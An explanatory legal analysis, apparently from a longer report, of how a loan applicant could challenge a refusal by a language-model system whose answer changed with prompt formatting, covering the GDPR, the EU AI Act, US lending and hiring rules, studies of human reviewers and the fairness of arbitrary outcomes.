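Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Either way, the lender must let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

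In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. In that case (C-634/21), the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores, and banks made the lending decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, whether Article 22 applies to Elena's result should depend more on how far the model's answer determined it than on who signed the letter.

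Article 15 gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In February 2025 the court interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), whose automated credit check had led a phone company to refuse someone a contract of about €10 a month. The person must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

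This gives Elena a good argument for getting a description of the template, since it is part of the procedure the lender applied. But the court also suggested that a company could explain a result by showing how different personal data would have changed it. The lender could accurately write that €150 more would have been enough, without mentioning JSON. The case wasn't about language models, so it doesn't settle whether such an answer would be acceptable.

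Elena may get further by asking for the text itself. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In a 2023 case about another credit agency, CRIF (C-487/21), the court held that the copy must be a faithful reproduction, and that it can include whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights. Elena can argue that a prompt describing her finances is such a document, but the lender may not have kept the prompt.

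If she does get the text, an ordinary factual error may be the most useful thing she finds in it, because a complaint about an error is much easier to win than one about layout. If a template changed 48 weeks to 48 months, for example, the text contains a false statement about her, and Article 16 lets her demand a correction.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The change would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would help lenders, but people would keep the right to contest the result. The proposal belongs to the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026, but it is a separate bill. The AI law's official text on EUR-Lex amends the AI Act and two product-safety regulations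 but not the GDPR, so Article 22 stays as it is unless the separate bill passes.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including credit scoring and the selection of job applicants. The Omnibus moved most duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, but not all of them:

| Article | Subject | Date for Annex III systems |
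|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explanation for the affected person | 2 August 2026, though its use before December 2027 is open to dispute |

Even after 2027, the logs may not contain what Elena needs. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor their operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the input data that led to a match. A lender could argue that a log with the time, the model version and the answer is enough. A regulator might disagree, because the prompt is relevant to monitoring.

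Article 15 of the AI Act looks more promising because it deals with inconsistency directly. It requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects", according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings.

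A provider could meet a narrow reading of the consistency requirement by keeping average accuracy steady. A model that is 80% accurate with both JSON and a list would qualify, even if hundreds of people in a thousand get different answers in the two formats. The resilience requirement fits Elena's case better, because a robust system should withstand a harmless change of layout. But the article doesn't set a maximum flip rate. It also regulates how companies build systems and gives Elena no right to a new decision.

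She could complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The Omnibus also strengthened a route through equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights. They can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation, which it must request from the system's provider or user where necessary (amended Article 77, EUR-Lex). An equality body could therefore get technical details that a single applicant would struggle to obtain.

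Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives Elena herself a right. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers cases in which a human decides based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which is one reason its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc.

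The timing could also keep Elena from relying on Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the postponed parts. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then. Elena could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

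Lenders with older systems have a stronger defense. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to companies that provide or use a high-risk system from before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Since the exemption refers to the whole regulation, it may include Article 86. A bank that installs its credit model in 2026 and doesn't change it later might never owe Elena an explanation under the Act.

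It therefore matters whether a new template counts as a significant change in design, which the regulation leaves open. In the tests by Zhang, Ye and Zha, replacing an array with sentences or JSON changed 14% to 19% of decisions, though an engineer may see such a change as a minor edit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm, describes the legal test as whether a company has "substantially modified" the system. Elsewhere the Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A template that leaves average accuracy the same might not meet that definition, even if it changes many individual decisions.

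If Article 86 does apply, the format should count as a "main element" when it changed the result. BEUC, the European consumer organization, supports this reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), where it argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But a lender can't explain an effect it has never looked for, and Article 86 doesn't expressly require it to run Elena's record in another format.

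### The United States

Several of the US rules were under revision at the end of 2025, so a claimant should check the current version of each before relying on it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle Elena to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to name the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the word "income" could be enough.

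Elena could argue that income wasn't the principal reason, since the same income was enough with most other templates. The lender would reply that it considered her income, not the template. The lender's position looks stronger under the current rules.

Regulation B may help her more through its rule on records. For consumer loans, a lender must keep the application for 25 months, along with other written or recorded information used to evaluate it. The assembled prompt fits that description well. If the lender kept only the database row, it has the facts about her but not the text given to the model.

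A disparate impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group, such as women or Black applicants. In employment cases, the claimant has to identify the practice and show its effect on the group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that serves the same purpose with less harm.

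The last step is unusually easy for the claimant when the dispute is over a template, because an employer would find it hard to argue that it needs JSON, and switching to a list costs almost nothing. The step before is much harder, because one person's changed result doesn't show a gap between groups. The claimant needs results for many applicants in both formats, probably more than a thousand from each group, and the employer holds that data.

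Federal support for disparate impact claims weakened in 2025. In April, the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement lower priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Job applicants can still sue on their own, because the employment test is set by statute and a presidential order can't change it.

New York City's hiring law, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and the employer publishes the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, this ratio is 0.83 under both templates, so such an audit would miss all 160 changed decisions. The law also does not give rejected candidates a right to an explanation.

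Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, comes closest to what Elena would want. After an unfavorable decision, a company would have to state the main reasons and how the AI system contributed to them. It would also have to let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 to leave time for amendments. Even as passed, the law didn't require the company to test other formats.

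### Would a human reviewer put it right?

Several of these laws rely on a human reviewer to catch mistakes, which works only if the reviewer doesn't simply adopt the model's answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the 2026 study of college admissions, tested this on 19,545 real applications at a selective American university.

The university had two conventional models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. They used the same information about each applicant, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. Their accuracy was similar, yet they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each application.

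Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers found little evidence that the arbitrary difference swayed the officers.

That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because the confidence interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the result is compatible with the higher score raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

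The breakdown by size of disagreement also seems to contain a mistake. When the first model gave the higher score by three steps, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants if officers saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. The study lists this as a negative effect, but by its own definition it is positive. The signs are reversed for every gap size in that half of the breakdown, though not in the overall result. Recalculating from the published admission rates gives this:

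| Difference between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 to 6 steps | 7,875 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

For the second row, the difference is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tries. The result is still tentative, because the groups were chosen after the data were collected and the effect was strongly negative for applicants whose scores differed by five steps. But it fits with officers ignoring small differences between scores and responding to some of the larger ones.

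In either case, the setting favored human judgment. The officers were experienced and read essays and references that the models partly lacked. They used the score to decide where to focus, and the university never used it as a cutoff. A loan clerk who sees "refuse" on the screen and has a minute to confirm it is in a very different position. The study can't show whether the officers discounted the score sensibly or hardly looked at it.

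Elena's legal position also depends on how often the lender's employees overrule the model. If they nearly always follow it, the format matters a great deal, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it likely that Article 22 applies. The format matters less if they often overrule the model, and Article 22 then probably doesn't apply. The lender's record of how often they do so would be useful evidence for her.

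### Is arbitrariness a wrong in itself?

Most of these laws deal with missing information or with discrimination. Elena's simpler complaint is that a lender should be able to justify a refusal by pointing to something about the person or the loan, and the choice of JSON is not a fact about either.

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that people whose results depend on arbitrary choices can't tell which applications are worth making, and can't plan as well as people whose results are predictable. The harm grows if many companies use the same system. Suppose five lenders each have a 50% chance of refusing Elena. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If all five use the same model and template, and the outcome depends on whether that template suits her record, they will all make the same decision,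 so the chance is 50%.

One reply is that every cutoff is arbitrary for people close to it. A lender that requires a score of 0.60 refuses someone with 0.599 and approves someone with 0.601, although the difference means nothing. Zhang and colleagues also found that format changes mostly affect cases in which the model is unsure. On this view, the template only decides cases that the evidence leaves open, which have to be decided somehow.

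This reply is partly right. Elena isn't entitled to a loan because some template would have approved it, and no template is the correct one. But a lender has a reason to choose one cutoff over another, since raising it reduces both loans and defaults. Switching templates can lead the lender to refuse some people and approve just as many others, with no benefit to anyone. And in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the unstable cases included most of the quarter in which the model was least confident, which is a lot of people to treat as too close to call.

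If close cases have to be decided by chance, a lender could also hold an open lottery among borderline applicants. They would all have the same odds, and a person who lost at one lender might win at the next. *Systemizing Multiplicity* similarly argues that deliberate randomness can prevent the same people from losing everywhere. An untested template offers neither benefit. Elena's strongest complaint is therefore that the lender let the outcome depend on an accident of formatting that it could easily have noticed.

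Another answer is to settle disagreements between models in the person's favor. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff use a scoring system to help judge the risk that someone will return to prison. They built many similarly accurate models and found that the models agreed far more than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models still disagree, they propose giving each person the lowest of the risk scores.

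A lender could copy this by approving anyone who passes under at least one template, but it would have to make more loans. If two templates each approve half of all applicants and disagree on 15% of them, the rule raises the approval rate from 50% to 57.5%. Many of the additional borrowers would be weak, and the lender might respond by raising its cutoff for everyone. The rule can't work for an employer with one vacancy. The choice of which templates to include would also remain arbitrary.

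Under anti-discrimination law, arbitrariness usually matters only if it affects some groups more than others. Ganesh and colleagues argue that more arbitrary treatment of a protected group could itself count as discrimination in hiring under Canadian law. Suppose an employer shortlists 30% of men and 30% of women, but changing the template would change the result for 10% of the men and 20% of the women. Comparing selection rates would show no disparity, but the women would have a claim under their argument. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that legal arguments about arbitrariness are still scarce.

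### What a challenger would need

To show that the format decided her case, Elena would need three things from the lender:

1. **The exact input text.** This means the complete prompt as the model received it, including hidden instructions, the date and any solved examples. A new prompt built from the database row may differ from the original, especially if the software cut the record or has changed since.
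2. **The configuration.** She needs the same details that an auditor would record, from the model version to the cutoff. If the lender compared her with other applicants, she also needs the order in which they appeared, with their details removed.
3. **A rerun under other formats.** The lender, or an expert with access to the same model, runs her record again in the original format and in several alternatives.

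The rerun has to separate format from chance. Suppose the model refuses Elena in all 20 runs with JSON and approves her in all 20 with a list. Her true chance of approval is then very probably below 14% with JSON and above 86% with the list, since

0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

and noise can't explain the difference. If the model approves her 9 times out of 20 with JSON and 12 times with the list, there is no good evidence that format matters. Her complaint would then be that the lender relied on a single run of an unstable system.

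Elena, like a lender looking for a flattering audit result, may be tempted to try formats until one gives the answer she wants. If she tries enough, one will probably approve her, as it would most borderline applicants. So both sides should agree on the formats before anyone runs them. If five of six plausible formats approve her, she has a strong case that the refusal was an accident of formatting. If only one does, the refusal probably reflects her record, and she would do better to contest the facts in it. An even split is a good reason for a human to decide without seeing the model's answer.

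Testing six formats 20 times each takes 120 requests, which cost very little for a short loan record. Access is a greater obstacle than cost because vendors retire old models, and a rerun on a newer one can't show what the old one would have done. As soon as she gets the refusal, Elena should ask the lender to preserve the prompt and settings and to do the rerun while the model is still available.
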